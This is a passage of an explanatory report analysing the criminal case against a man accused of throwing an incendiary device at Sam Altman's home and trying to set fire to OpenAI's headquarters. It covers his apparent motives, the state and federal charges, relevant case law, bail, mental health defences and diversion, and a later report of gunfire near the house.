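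This reading explains why the suspect chose Altman and then OpenAI's headquarters, and why he listed other executives. It also explains why he put his name on a confession, which might otherwise look irrational. If he hoped to lead by example, people needed to know who he was and why he had done it.

The political reading also suggests how his thinking could have changed between January and April. He had told Mills that one person wouldn't make much of a dent. The document seems to answer that objection, because its writer planned to go first and gave others a list of whom to attack next. He had also noticed how many people excused the killing of Thompson, and may have expected similar sympathy. This is a guess based on a few published phrases, but a sane person with his beliefs could take each of these steps.

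Nothing public explains why the suspect gave up on regulation so quickly. In January he still thought it could work. It is also unclear what he wanted his targets to do. A last warning normally comes with a demand, but the only one the complaint mentions is the call for Altman to redeem himself. Many thousands of people have watched the same videos and share his fear of extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

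Illness could explain some of these gaps. It would help explain the timing, since the decline his lawyers describe falls between the interview and the attack or shortly before. It might also explain the reference to a divine sign, the unexplained night in Redding, and his decision to go on to a guarded office building after police had reason to be looking for him. None of these is strong evidence of illness by itself. He came from a churchgoing family, so religious language would have been natural to him, and someone who wanted publicity might not have tried hard to escape.

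Illness explains much less about why he chose Altman. His fear of extinction should not be treated as a symptom, because some of the most respected scientists in AI share it and he could clearly explain how he reached it. A belief that God had chosen him for the task, or that Altman was sending him messages, would suggest illness. The published evidence shows no such belief, although the unpublished parts of the document or his medical records might.

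The weeks of preparation Cobo points to would rule out a sudden outburst, but they are weaker evidence against mental illness. People acting on delusions can still make orderly plans, including renting cars, booking hotels and buying kerosene.

The two sides disagree less about the suspect's beliefs than their public statements suggest. Ward has described him as someone who publicly advocated "peaceful measures" to address the danger of AI. On her account, his beliefs were genuine and his illness changed how he acted on them. Prosecutors do not have to deny that he was ill to argue that he intended to kill.

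The most likely explanation is therefore that he chose Altman and justified the attack based on his beliefs, and that illness made it easier for him to act on them. But this explanation would fit almost any evidence unless someone can estimate how much his beliefs and his illness each contributed. Dates would help most with that estimate. Illness would explain less if he drafted the list of names or bought the gun before his health declined, and much more if his psychiatrist's notes from February and March record delusions about Altman or a divine mission.

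## The state and federal charges

Prosecutors don't have to prove why Moreno-Gama acted, but for the most serious charges they have to prove what he meant to happen when he threw the bottle. One of the federal charges also depends on what the buildings were used for.

### Two prosecutions for one night

The US Constitution forbids trying anyone twice for the same offence. The Supreme Court has long treated an offence as a breach of one government's law, so an act that breaks both California and federal law can be two offences. The court upheld this rule 7-2 in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), in which Alabama and the federal government had both prosecuted a man over the same gun.

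Under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors should not follow a state case with a federal one over the same conduct unless the state case left an important federal interest unsatisfied, but a defendant can't enforce that policy in court. Section 656 of California's Penal Code offers more protection, barring a state prosecution if another government has already convicted or acquitted the defendant for the same act. Judges compare the physical acts behind the two cases rather than the names of the crimes. If the federal case finished first, Moreno-Gama's lawyers could try to get overlapping state charges dismissed, so state prosecutors have a reason to go first.

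### The state charges

The San Francisco District Attorney announced eleven state charges, eight for the attack on the house and three for the events at OpenAI's headquarters. Some coverage includes only the eight house charges. The table gives the Penal Code's prison terms for a single conviction on each charge, before any additions to the sentence.

| Place | Charge | Main thing to prove | Prison term |
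| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | Attempted murder (two counts) | intent to kill Altman; intent to kill the guard | life with possible parole if premeditated, otherwise 5 to 9 years |
| House | Igniting a destructive device with intent to murder | intent to murder | life with possible parole |
| House | Possessing a destructive device with intent to injure | intent to harm or frighten people, or to damage property | 3 to 7 years |
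| House | Possessing a destructive device in a public place | reckless or malicious possession | 2 to 6 years |
| House | Attempted arson | an attempt to burn the house | 16 months to 3 years |
| House | Arson of a gate | deliberate, malicious burning | 16 months to 3 years |
| House | Possessing an incendiary device | intent to start a fire with it | up to 3 years |
| Headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building | an attempt to burn it | 16 months to 3 years |
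| Headquarters | Possessing a flammable substance | intent to start a fire with it | up to 3 years |
| Headquarters | Attempted criminal threats | intent to put someone in lasting fear | up to 18 months |

Jenkins told reporters that the state charges carried between 19 years and life, according to the Associated Press. In the reported remarks, she did not explain the lower figure. Someone serving life for attempted premeditated murder can first seek parole after seven years. Two consecutive terms would therefore account for 14 of the 19 years, and the other five may come from other counts.

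The terms in the table can't simply be added together, because California generally allows only one punishment for a single act, even if it broke several laws. There is an exception for violent crimes against more than one victim. Most of the eight house charges involve the same bottle, so a conviction on all of them would not bring eight separate sentences.

In California, burning an inhabited house, even slightly, is arson, punishable by three to eight years in prison. Jenkins's office charged completed arson only for the gate and attempted arson for the house, so it apparently accepts that the house itself didn't burn.

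The evidence of attempted arson at the headquarters is fairly strong, given the kerosene, the lighter and the threat that the guards reported. He lit nothing there, but California's attempted arson law covers earlier steps than most attempt laws do, including acts "preliminary" to setting a fire. Prosecutors probably charged the threats as an attempt because the completed crime requires the victim to have felt sustained fear, and guards who confronted him within minutes may not have.

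### What attempted murder requires

Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill and a direct step towards killing that goes beyond planning or preparation. Renting a car and buying kerosene would probably count only as preparation. Throwing a lit firebomb at somebody's home is a direct step if the aim was to kill, so the argument is almost entirely about whether the defendant intended to kill.

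Prosecutors must prove more about intent than they would if the fire had killed someone. In California, a person who sets a deadly fire can be guilty of murder without intending to kill, for instance by knowingly endangering life. Attempted murder requires intent to kill, so Moreno-Gama is not guilty of it if he knew the fire might kill but meant only to frighten Altman.

The document is the main evidence of intent towards Altman. The admission that Villalobos quoted from it comes close to naming the offence, and courts usually allow prosecutors to use a defendant's own writing against him. Prosecutors would first have to show that he wrote it, but the name on it and the emailed version should make that fairly easy. The San Francisco District Attorney also points to the hour of the attack, when the target "would be sleeping and most vulnerable". This is much weaker evidence than the document,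 because an attacker who wanted only to damage property might choose the same hour to avoid being seen.

The defence's best evidence is the throw itself, because a jury could conclude that someone who had weeks to prepare a killing would have chosen a better method than a single bottle. But an incompetent attempt is still an attempt, and a poor plan is weaker evidence of harmless intentions when the person who made it also seems to have written about his victim's death.

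Trevisan's alternative theory, that the defendant meant to flush people out of the house, slightly weakens the prosecution's case. Under that theory, the killing would have come later and by other means, so the defence could argue that the throw was still preparation. The simpler theory, that he meant the fire to kill, looks easier to prove.

Altman's absence, if he was away, would not necessarily help the defendant. In California, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible to complete, if it would have been a crime under the facts as he believed them to be. In *People v. Lee Kong* (1892), the state's Supreme Court upheld a conviction for assault with intent to murder against a man who had fired at the spot on a roof where he thought a policeman was hiding, although the policeman was on another part of the roof.

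Attempted murder carries a life term only if prosecutors formally allege that it was premeditated and the jury agrees. The District Attorney's announcement lists an allegation that the defendant personally used the device, but none of premeditation. But Jenkins described a premeditated plot, according to ABC News (2026), so the charging papers may well contain the allegation. Even without it, the defendant could face life in prison, because igniting a destructive device with intent to murder carries a life term by itself.

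### The count for the guard

The charge of attempting to murder the security guard is harder to prove. California requires an intent to kill each alleged victim, and an intent to kill Altman doesn't transfer to someone nearby.

California's "kill zone" theory offers a way around this. It covers an attacker who tries to ensure one victim's death by killing everyone around him, as with a bomb on an airliner. The state's Supreme Court narrowed the theory in *People v. Canizales* (2019). Jurors can use it only if the sole reasonable reading of the evidence is that the defendant meant to kill everyone within a certain area and the other victim was inside it. Knowingly exposing a bystander to danger is not enough.

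A single bottle and a small fire on a gate don't suggest that the attacker meant to kill everyone in a large area. ABC News reported that the guard was at the home during the attack, but it isn't clear from published accounts whether he was indoors or whether the attacker knew he was there. Prosecutors have some evidence of a general willingness to kill, since guards at the headquarters say the suspect spoke of killing anyone inside. But that was more than an hour later, at a different building, and the published passages of the document don't mention guards. If a jury splits on the two attempted murder counts, it is more likely to reject the one involving the guard.

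### "A property crime at best"

After the first state hearing, Ward argued that the authorities had overcharged the case. Bloomberg Government quoted her as calling it "a property crime at best" and accusing them of turning vandalism into a "life exposure case" to win a billionaire's support. Jenkins answered that the evidence showed intent to murder and that she would have treated an attack on "any average San Franciscan" the same way.

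Ward's phrase accurately describes the result, since a gate burned and nobody was hurt. It is a much less convincing description of the alleged crime, because it leaves out the document and because at least one person was at the house when the bottle landed. To agree with her, a jury would have to decide that a man who wrote of Altman surviving "by some miracle" did not intend to kill him, or that illness had left him unable to form that intent.

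Even a jury that accepted most of the defence's "property crime" account could still convict him of a serious felony. The charge of possessing a destructive device with intent to injure carries up to seven years in prison, and the underlying statute also covers using such a device to terrify someone or destroy property. Whether he faces that outcome or a possible life sentence depends on whether he intended to kill, which is why Ward concentrates on intent.

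The complaint about favouritism is harder to test. Nuha Abusamra, another of his public defenders, asked at the bail hearing whether the court would treat the case the same way if the victim were "a normal member of the public". Trevisan called the suggestion "offensive and untrue", according to Courthouse News. Mission Local reported that attempted murder was already among the charges when he was booked into jail on the day of the attack, along with exploding a destructive device with intent to injure. But the police knew by then whose house it was, so the early charge doesn't rule out favouritism.

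The best test would be to compare the charges with those in other San Francisco firebombings of occupied homes where the victim was not a public figure. Neither side appears to have made this comparison in court.

### The federal charges

One of the two charges in the federal complaint is attempting to maliciously damage or destroy property by fire or explosives, under Section 844(i) of Title 18 of the US Code. The law applies to property used in interstate or foreign commerce, or in an activity affecting it. The charge carries five to twenty years in prison, and a judge can't normally go below the minimum.

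The other charge, possession of an unregistered firearm under section 5861(d) of Title 26, carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The "firearm" is the incendiary device, because the legal definition includes destructive devices such as incendiary bombs. Title 26 is the federal tax code, and its firearms rules grew out of a 1934 law that taxed weapons such as machine guns and required their registration. Anyone who possesses an incendiary bomb must have it listed in a national register. Since people don't register Molotov cocktails, the law in practice bans them.

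To convict him of this, prosecutors must show that he possessed the device, knew what it was, and had not registered it. They don't need to show that he knew about the register. The ATF, the federal firearms agency, confirmed to Villalobos that nothing was registered in the defendant's name. Police say they recovered incendiary devices from him at the headquarters, so the charge doesn't depend on identifying who threw the bottle at the house, and it doesn't require an intent to hurt anyone. It is probably the easiest of the charges to prove.

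The gun that a housekeeper reportedly found in his hotel room is a different object, and neither set of charges includes possessing it. An ordinary pistol or rifle isn't a "firearm" under the tax code's definition and would not normally appear in the register. SFist and other outlets correctly refer to federal "firearms charges", but a reader who knows about the gun in the hotel room could easily assume that the charges are about it.

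### A firebombed house and *Jones v. United States*

The federal arson charge is weakest on the requirement that the property be used in commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jones v. United States* (2000) also involved a Molotov cocktail. Dewey Jones threw one into his cousin's home in Indiana, and the fire badly damaged the house, which the family used only as a residence. Federal prosecutors won a conviction under section 844(i), and Jones received 35 years in prison for that and two related counts. An appeals court upheld the conviction.

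The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* addresses whether section 844(i) applies to the arson of a private home and, if so, whether the Constitution allows Congress to make such arson a federal crime. Congress has no general power to punish crime, and this law relies on its power over commerce between the states.

The government argued that the cousin's house was "used" in commerce because it had a mortgage from a lender in another state, insurance from a company in another state, and natural gas from outside Indiana. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that argument. She wrote that a building is "used" in commerce only if it plays an active part in commercial activity, rather than having a passive connection to it. Almost every house has a mortgage, an insurance policy or a gas pipe, so the government's reading would have excluded hardly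 any buildings. The court held that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home with no commercial purpose.

That answer to the first question allowed the U.S. Supreme Court to avoid the second. The justices also wanted to preserve the division of work between the federal government and the states, and they called arson "a paradigmatic common-law state crime". Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Antonin Scalia, wrote that he took no position on whether the law is constitutional for all commercial buildings.

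On the published facts, Altman's houses are the same kind of property as the one in Indiana, though presumably worth far more. Villalobos described both as residences that Altman owned. The complaint's only allegation about commerce is that OpenAI "operates in interstate and foreign commerce", which doesn't change what the houses are used for. For section 844(i) to cover either house, prosecutors would need evidence that it also served a business, perhaps as a working office or a rental property. Lower courts have applied the section to some homes that doubled as business premises. The presence of security guards seems a weaker argument, since their job was to protect the residents.

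OpenAI's headquarters doesn't have this problem, because a company that sells products worldwide clearly uses its main office in commerce. Prosecutors regularly apply section 844(i) to business premises. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Mesa Man Indicted for Torching Tesla Property*, for instance, announced federal arson charges over a fire at a car dealership in Arizona.

The case over the headquarters is harder because nothing burned there. Moreno-Gama is accused of getting no further than the doors, while the man in Arizona allegedly put fire-starter logs beside the building there and poured petrol on them. For an attempt, federal law requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, meaning an act that strongly confirms the intention. Arriving with kerosene and a lighter, hitting the doors with a chair and, if the guards are right, announcing a plan to burn the place down should be enough.

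So *Jones* probably can't defeat the federal arson charge, and the five-year minimum would still apply if a jury convicted the defendant over the headquarters alone. But *Jones* could prevent a federal arson conviction for the attack on Altman's home. No reported filing in the case raises *Jones*. The defendant's federal lawyers may have had no occasion to raise it, because defendants usually make this kind of argument against an indictment or after the government presents its evidence at trial.

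Federal prosecutors have other options if they want a count that covers the house. Subsection (d) of the same statute, 18 U.S.C. § 844, punishes carrying an explosive across state lines with the intent to use it against a person or building. The interstate travel satisfies the commerce requirement, so the building itself need not be used in commerce. But prosecutors would have to show that he brought the incendiary material from outside California, and they have not said where he got the kerosene. A charge of interstate stalking, which they used against Luigi Mangione, can also be based on a journey made with the intent to kill.

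For now, only the state case deals directly with the alleged attempt to kill Altman. Trying to murder a private citizen is not in itself a federal crime. The federal arson charge may also overlap less with the state charges under section 656 if it is based only on events at the headquarters. A federal verdict on the chair and the kerosene would give the defence a reason to challenge the state charges over the headquarters, but a much weaker reason to challenge those over the bottle at the house.

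### Domestic terrorism

U.S. Attorney Missakian promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed a political aim. Local News Matters quoted his full sentence, but other reports left out the condition. The Associated Press quoted only the promise to treat the attack as terrorism, and Bloomberg Government wrote that it "was being treated" that way. KEYT, a California television station, carried a report that the suspect could face charges related to domestic terrorism.

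No federal offence is called domestic terrorism. US law defines it as crimes dangerous to human life, committed mainly within the country, that appear intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population, to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, or to affect government conduct by means such as assassination. The definition affects which investigators take a case and what powers they can use. Villalobos's assignment includes domestic terrorism, but the complaint does not apply the term to Moreno-Gama.

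The terrorism label could greatly increase the recommended sentence. Federal judges start from guidelines that recommend a range based on the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. A terrorism adjustment raises the offense by 12 levels, to at least level 32, and puts even a first offender in the highest criminal history category. The lowest range it can produce is 210 to 262 months, or about 17 to 22 years. Without it, a first offender convicted of arson that knowingly endangered life could start at level 24, with a range of 51 to 63 months. In this case, the five-year minimum would raise the bottom of that range to 60 months. A judge who found that the defendant had intended to kill could go much higher even without the adjustment. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but the two charges together cap the sentence at 30 years.

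The adjustment has a narrower test than the general definition. The crime must be on a set list, which includes section 844(i), and the defendant must have aimed to influence government conduct by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. Frightening private executives isn't enough. This is an obstacle for prosecutors because the published parts of the document are addressed to Altman and contain threats against company leaders and investors, but no demand on any government. Moreno-Gama had said in January that he wanted AI regulation, and prosecutors could argue that he hoped violence would bring it about, but they would need evidence connecting that hope to the attack, which the unpublished parts of the document might contain.

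Prosecutors also have a lot of discretion over whether to seek the terrorism adjustment. After Urooj Rahman threw a Molotov cocktail into an empty police car in Brooklyn during the protests of May 2020, she and Colinford Mattis, who drove her, faced charges with a 45-year minimum. They pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and the government at first sought the adjustment but later dropped the request and agreed to a new plea deal. Rahman got 15 months and Mattis a year and a day, even though an attack on a police car is much more obviously connected with government than one on a private house.

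In Moreno-Gama's case, the question would formally arise only after a conviction. Nothing published by July shows that prosecutors had concluded the attack met either test.

### Whether the charges have changed

The charges seem to have stayed the same through the spring and early summer. When the defendant first appeared in federal court, the Courthouse News article *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* mentioned "new charges", but the two it listed are those in the complaint. On 8 July, ABC7 San Francisco reported that he still faced both federal and state charges.

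None of this coverage mentions a federal indictment, the grand jury accusation that a serious federal case needs before trial unless the defendant waives it. The magistrate had set a preliminary hearing for 12 May, which an indictment would have made unnecessary. The two sides may have agreed to extend the deadlines while the state case went ahead.

If an indictment comes, it could look quite different from the complaint. According to a report in Newsday (2025), the complaint against Mohamed Sabry Soliman, who is accused of throwing Molotov cocktails at demonstrators in Boulder, Colorado, contained one federal hate crime count, and the indictment contained twelve. The report described adding charges at that stage as routine. An indictment of Moreno-Gama would also be the natural place for prosecutors to specify which building the arson charge covers.

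## Detention, mental illness and the progress of the case

Moreno-Gama remained in custody from his arrest until at least early July 2026. His mental health came up repeatedly in court, first in the argument over bail and later as possible grounds for treatment instead of a trial.

### The first hearings

When the San Francisco District Attorney's office announced the charges on 13 April, it said it would ask for Moreno-Gama to be held without bail because of the risk to public safety. Judge Wine agreed the next day. According to PBS News' *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), Moreno-Gama kept his gaze down during the brief hearing and softly answered "yes" when the judge asked whether he agreed to postpone his arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea. His lawyers had asked for the three-week delay. Bloomberg Government reported that Wine also issued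 a protective order forbidding him to approach or contact Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives if he is ever released.

Ward, his public defender, told reporters afterwards that he was autistic and that an acute mental health crisis seemed to have driven his actions. Jenkins, the District Attorney, said there was no evidence of mental health issues. Courthouse News quoted her as saying she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". She may not have seen any medical records by then. Her description also doesn't rule out psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations or delusions, because a person can diligently pursue a mission based on a delusion.

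The first federal hearing took place on 1 May, before Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson. Prosecutors asked him to detain Moreno-Gama as a danger to the community and a flight risk. Jodi Linker, the federal public defender, said she would normally seek release but saw no reason to while the state was holding him. She reserved the right to seek it later. Hixson remanded Moreno-Gama to the custody of the US Marshals and set a preliminary hearing for 12 May.

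On 5 May Ward pleaded not guilty in state court and asked for a mental health evaluation. Wine granted the request and scheduled a hearing later that month to discuss the results, according to Newsday.

### The bail ruling

California's constitution gives most defendants a right to bail. One exception covers violent felonies, if the evidence of guilt is strong and the judge finds a substantial likelihood that release would result in great bodily harm to others. The judge must find this by clear and convincing evidence, which means that it is highly probable. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. In *In re Humphrey* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that judges must also consider less restrictive options, such as electronic monitoring, before they detain anyone.

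At the bail hearing, Ward asked Wine to release her client on his promise to return, or to set bail at $10,000. She argued that he was neither dangerous nor likely to flee. He had no criminal record, his mother had moved to support him through the case, and he had "ample support" from his church in Texas and from local churches, Courthouse News reported.

Trevisan, for the prosecution, called him "extraordinarily dangerous" and opposed any bail. She cited the weeks of alleged planning and pointed out that his family and community had not stopped him in April. This was a good answer to Ward's argument, since his parents said they had already been trying to get him help. The defence could reply that he was far from home at the time of the alleged attack and that his mother would now be nearby. But a parent would have found it hard to guarantee the safety of everyone on his alleged list of targets.

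Wine found clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public, citing the violence towards Altman and the planning. He accepted that the defendant might be "seriously mentally ill", but said that his job at a bail hearing was to protect the public. The illness may even have hurt the defence's case for bail, because if psychosis had caused the attack, its return could cause another. Wine would have needed some assurance that treatment was working. Courthouse News doesn't mention a detailed treatment plan or any discussion of house arrest or monitoring.

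Even with a different ruling, the federal case would probably have kept him in custody. Federal law presumes detention when there is probable cause that a defendant committed certain terrorism-related crimes, including arson under section 844(i). The presumption applies whether or not prosecutors call the attack terrorism. The defence can rebut it with evidence that he would be safe to release, but Linker had not yet tried.

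### The redacted doctor's report

Trevisan also complained that the defence was relying on his illness while hiding the evidence for it. She said most of the doctor's report she had received was blacked out, and called this "misleading". Ward replied that the defence had handed over what it intended to use, and that prosecutors weren't entitled to anything more until 30 days before trial.

Ward's deadline comes from California's rules on sharing evidence. The defence must disclose the reports of experts it plans to call at trial, normally at least 30 days beforehand, but can withhold material it doesn't plan to use. If it then makes the defendant's mental state an issue at trial, prosecutors can ask the court to let their own expert examine him. So Ward had a sound legal basis for withholding the material in May. But Trevisan reasonably questioned how much weight the redacted report deserved,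 because a doctor's conclusions are hard to challenge without the observations behind them. The redacted parts could contain a different diagnosis, an account of what the defendant said about the attack, or private family history unrelated to the case.

The public evidence of psychosis comes only from the defendant's lawyers and parents, and no prosecution expert is known to have examined him.

### Competence, intent and insanity

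Illness can affect a California prosecution in several separate ways. They concern different periods of the defendant's life and have very different results.

| Issue | What the court asks | Who has to prove it | If the defence succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Can he take part in the case now? | whoever says he can't | the case stops while doctors try to restore him, for up to two years |
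| Intent | Did he mean to kill when he threw the bottle? | prosecutors, beyond reasonable doubt | acquittal on the charges that require that intent |
| Insanity | Could he understand what he was doing, and that it was wrong? | the defendant, as more likely than not | commitment for treatment, usually in a state hospital, possibly for life |
| Diversion | Did a disorder contribute, and can he be treated safely? | mostly the defence | treatment for up to two years, then dismissal |

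A defendant is incompetent to stand trial if a mental disorder or developmental disability prevents him from understanding the proceedings or rationally helping his lawyer, regardless of how ill he was during the crime. When a judge formally doubts a defendant's competence, the criminal case normally stops until the court resolves the question. But Wine held a contested bail hearing about a week after ordering the evaluation, and in July the court set a date for the next stage, so the evaluation was probably for some other purpose, such as assessing Moreno-Gama for diversion. Newsday didn't specify its type. At his first federal hearing, Moreno-Gama also affirmed that he understood the nature of the charges.

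California's rules on using mental illness to dispute intent are stricter than Ward's public comments might suggest. The state used to let defendants argue that illness had left them unable to form an intent, a defence called diminished capacity. In 1979 a San Francisco jury convicted Dan White only of voluntary manslaughter for killing the city's mayor, George Moscone, and Harvey Milk, a member of its governing board. The verdict caused outrage, and in 1981 the legislature abolished the defence. Lawyers can still use evidence of illness to argue that a defendant did not in fact intend to kill. Experts can describe the defendant's disorder to the jury, but they can't give an opinion on whether he intended to kill.

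Even severe psychosis often does not prevent a person from intending to kill. A man who wrongly believes that God has ordered him to kill his neighbour still means to do it. To disprove intent, Moreno-Gama's lawyers would need evidence that he was too confused to understand what a firebomb does, or that he thought he was only delivering a message. The statement in the document that he had killed or tried to kill Altman makes either hard to argue. Evidence of illness would also be little help against the arson charge over the gate, because California treats completed arson as a crime of general intent and prosecutors need to prove only a deliberate and malicious burning.

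An insanity defence concedes more and requires a separate plea. None of the coverage of the 5 May hearing mentions such a plea, though a judge can allow a defendant to add one before trial for good cause. A jury would first decide whether he committed the crimes and, if it convicted him, would then consider his sanity. He would have to show that, because of a mental disease or defect, he either could not understand what he was doing or could not tell right from wrong.

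The document is a problem for the defence here too. Its writer described the acts he was urging on others as crimes, and Moreno-Gama allegedly ran away after the throw. Both suggest that he knew the attack was illegal, but a defendant can know that and still be legally insane. In *People v. Stress* (1988), a California appeals court considered a man who had killed his wife to gain a public platform for exposing a conspiracy he had imagined. The court held that "wrong" means morally wrong by society's standards. A defendant may therefore be insane if his delusions leave him unable to see that society would condemn the act, but not if he simply rejects society's morality.

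Showing that he sincerely thought killing an AI executive was justified would therefore not help him. His lawyers would need to prove more, such as a delusion that everyone secretly approved of the attack. The remark about a divine sign is the closest thing in the published passages, but it falls far short of such a delusion. The burden would be even heavier in federal court, where a defendant must prove insanity by clear and convincing evidence.

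Autism is unlikely to provide a defence by itself, because it does not normally prevent a person from knowing that killing is wrong. It is a developmental condition that affects communication and often comes with intense, narrow interests. It could affect how a jury interprets the defendant's flat or overly literal statements, and a judge could consider it in sentencing.

### Who can get diversion

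Mental health diversion suspends the prosecution without deciding whether the defendant is guilty. *New law will change how mental health diversion is granted* (Saldaña, 2026) describes it as a programme created in 2018 for people who could prove they had a condition that might have played a role in the crime. Under section 1001.36 of the Penal Code, the defence has to show that an expert has diagnosed a recognised mental disorder. The rules became more generous to defendants in 2023. Since then, judges have had to assume that the disorder was a significant factor in the offence unless clear and convincing evidence shows that it did not cause, motivate or contribute to it.

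Under that rule, Moreno-Gama would have a good chance of qualifying. Even if prosecutors proved that he had feared AI for years and planned the attack for weeks, psychosis could still have contributed to his decision to carry it out. The excluded crimes include murder, voluntary manslaughter and several sexual offences, but not attempted murder.

To be suitable, he would then need an expert's opinion that the symptoms behind the offence would respond to treatment. He would have to agree to the treatment and, in most cases, give up his right to a speedy trial. The judge would also have to be satisfied that he could be treated in the community without too much danger to the public. Even if he met all of these conditions, under the law the judge "may" grant diversion but does not have to.

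If the judge grants mental health diversion, a defendant accused of a felony receives inpatient or outpatient treatment for up to two years, and the court gets regular progress reports. The prosecution can resume if he commits certain new crimes or does badly in the programme. If he does well, the judge dismisses the charges, and for most purposes the law treats the arrest as if it never happened.

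The safety condition would be his biggest obstacle, and it was changing during his case. Since 2018 the test has been whether the defendant poses "an unreasonable risk of danger to public safety", but this covers only the risk of a short list of extremely serious crimes, such as murder and attempted murder. On 29 June 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 46, which changes the test. *Santa Monica Hate Crime Assaults at Center of New Law* (Casuso, 2026) reports that the bill requires a judge to be satisfied that treating the defendant outside custody would not create "a substantial and undue risk" to anyone's physical safety. The bill had support from both parties, according to *A courthouse divided* (Wiseblood, 2026). Unless lawmakers passed it as an urgency measure, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

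The new test should make diversion harder to get for many defendants, because a risk of serious but non-fatal violence can now count. It probably makes less difference to Moreno-Gama, because prosecutors accuse him of trying to kill someone and of carrying a list of further targets, and a risk of killing would count under either test. Wine's finding in May that he was dangerous would not by itself rule out diversion, since someone too dangerous to release then could be safe enough after a year of successful treatment.

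### Two attempted murder cases

Judges have reached opposite decisions on diversion for defendants charged with attempted murder. Casuso described a homeless man accused of attacking three Black people in Santa Monica with a metal pipe, leaving a 64-year-old with a traumatic brain injury. Shortly before the attacks, he had left a psychiatric facility and failed to take his medication. A Los Angeles judge granted him a two-year diversion programme with supportive housing. The District Attorney's office appealed, and in September 2025 a unanimous appeals court ordered him to stand trial.

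Dharmesh Patel, a radiologist from Pasadena, had the better outcome. In January 2023 he drove his car off a cliff south of San Francisco with his wife and two children inside. All four survived, and prosecutors charged him with three counts of attempted murder. Defence doctors testified that he had been psychotically depressed and feared that someone would kidnap and abuse his children. A judge granted diversion in mid-2024 over prosecutors' objections. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the attempted murder charges. The timing matches the end of a two-year diversion programme, so he almost certainly completed it, but the court's stated reason for the dismissal is unconfirmed.

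Patel's case shows that a psychotic defendant accused of trying to kill several people can avoid a trial. Moreno-Gama would have a harder time doing the same. Patel's alleged victims were his own family, and his reported delusion gave doctors a specific symptom to treat. Moreno-Gama is accused of attacking a stranger for reasons he had partly worked out before any known illness. Treatment might end a psychosis without changing his beliefs about AI, and a judge would have to decide whether those beliefs were dangerous without the illness. His best argument is probably that he had held them for years without attacking anyone. Prosecutors could answer that he had started seeing a psychiatrist two months before the attack, although that may have been too little treatment to judge by.

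State diversion would also leave the federal charges in place. Federal defendants have no equivalent right to ask a judge for treatment instead of prosecution, and federal pretrial diversion requires prosecutors' agreement. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised to prosecute the case aggressively. Moreno-Gama could therefore win diversion in San Francisco and still face a five-year minimum sentence in the federal case.

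### Whether the defence wants diversion

In June SFist reported, without citing a source, that his lawyers were seeking diversion in the state case. On 8 July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that qualified him for diversion. But Ward told reporters after the hearing that the defence was not pursuing it "at this time", ABC7 San Francisco reported. She said he was now receiving treatment.

These reports can both be right. The defence may have been preparing an application in June, starting with the evaluation, and then decided to wait. SFist may also have treated the preparations as a formal request. Ward's statement is better evidence of the defence's position in July because it is later and comes from the lawyer who would make the application.

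The lawyers had good reasons to wait before applying for diversion. An application would probably require them to reveal more of the medical evidence they withheld in May, and the judge, who had just called their client a danger, might well reject it. California lets defendants apply until a trial begins or they plead guilty, so the lawyers lost little by contesting the charges first. If a judge threw out the attempted murder counts, the remaining case would look more like the "property crime" that Ward describes, and diversion would be easier to justify. The new safety test is one reason not to wait too long, since the old one may be slightly easier for their client to meet.

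The qualifying diagnosis would not prove that he was psychotic on 10 April, even if the court accepted it. The law covers nearly every condition in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, excluding only antisocial personality disorder and paedophilia, so depression or autism could qualify. The reports of the July hearing don't name his diagnosis.

### The preliminary hearing and the latest confirmed position

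The state court first scheduled the preliminary hearing for 15 May. California requires this hearing within ten court days of the plea unless the defendant agrees to wait or the court finds good cause for delay. It also sets a 60-day limit that only the defendant can waive. Both periods had passed by 8 July. The judge set a new date of 19 August after Moreno-Gama asked for what ABC7 San Francisco called a voluntary extension, so the delay was at least partly the defence's choice.

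Prosecutors have a much easier task at this hearing than at trial. They need only enough evidence for a reasonable person to strongly suspect that the defendant committed the crimes, and police officers can repeat what witnesses told them. The defence can question those officers and ask the judge to dismiss or reduce individual charges. Ward said in July that the District Attorney's "false narrative" might come to light at the hearing. The document and the video would probably be enough to support the count involving Altman, but the count involving the guard looks weaker.

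The last confirmed status of the state case dates from 8 July 2026, when Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty and was in custody awaiting the August hearing. It is unconfirmed whether that hearing took place or whether a judge has since sent the case to trial.

The federal case was also still pending on 8 July, but less is known about it. No indictment, plea agreement or trial date has been confirmed, nor has the outcome of the hearing due on 12 May. Linker said in May that she wanted "a fair and equitable resolution", which could include a plea agreement, perhaps one that settled both cases.

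## The gunfire near the house two days later

Before dawn on Sunday 12 April, guards at Altman's property reportedly heard a gunshot. Moreno-Gama had by then been in custody for nearly two days. Police arrested two people that day, and by Monday news outlets in several countries were reporting a second attack on Altman's home. The evidence that somebody fired a gun from a passing car is fairly good, but the evidence that the house was the target is much weaker. OpenAI said there was no sign that it was.

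### Two police accounts

The San Francisco Police Department published a press release, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), at 4:30 on Sunday afternoon. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, also described an initial police report, which is the source of nearly everything published about the shot itself. The two accounts differ in how much police assert.

| Detail | Press release | Initial police report, as the Standard described it |
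| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | officers responded at about 2:56 a.m. | the car stopped at 1:40 a.m. |
| Car | drove past "a residence" with two people inside | a Honda sedan that passed Altman's property, came back and stopped |
| Shot | "possible shots fired" | the passenger reached out of the window and apparently fired once |
| Evidence of a shot | not given | guards heard it, and cameras recorded the car and its licence plate |
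| Altman | no mention | the property is his |

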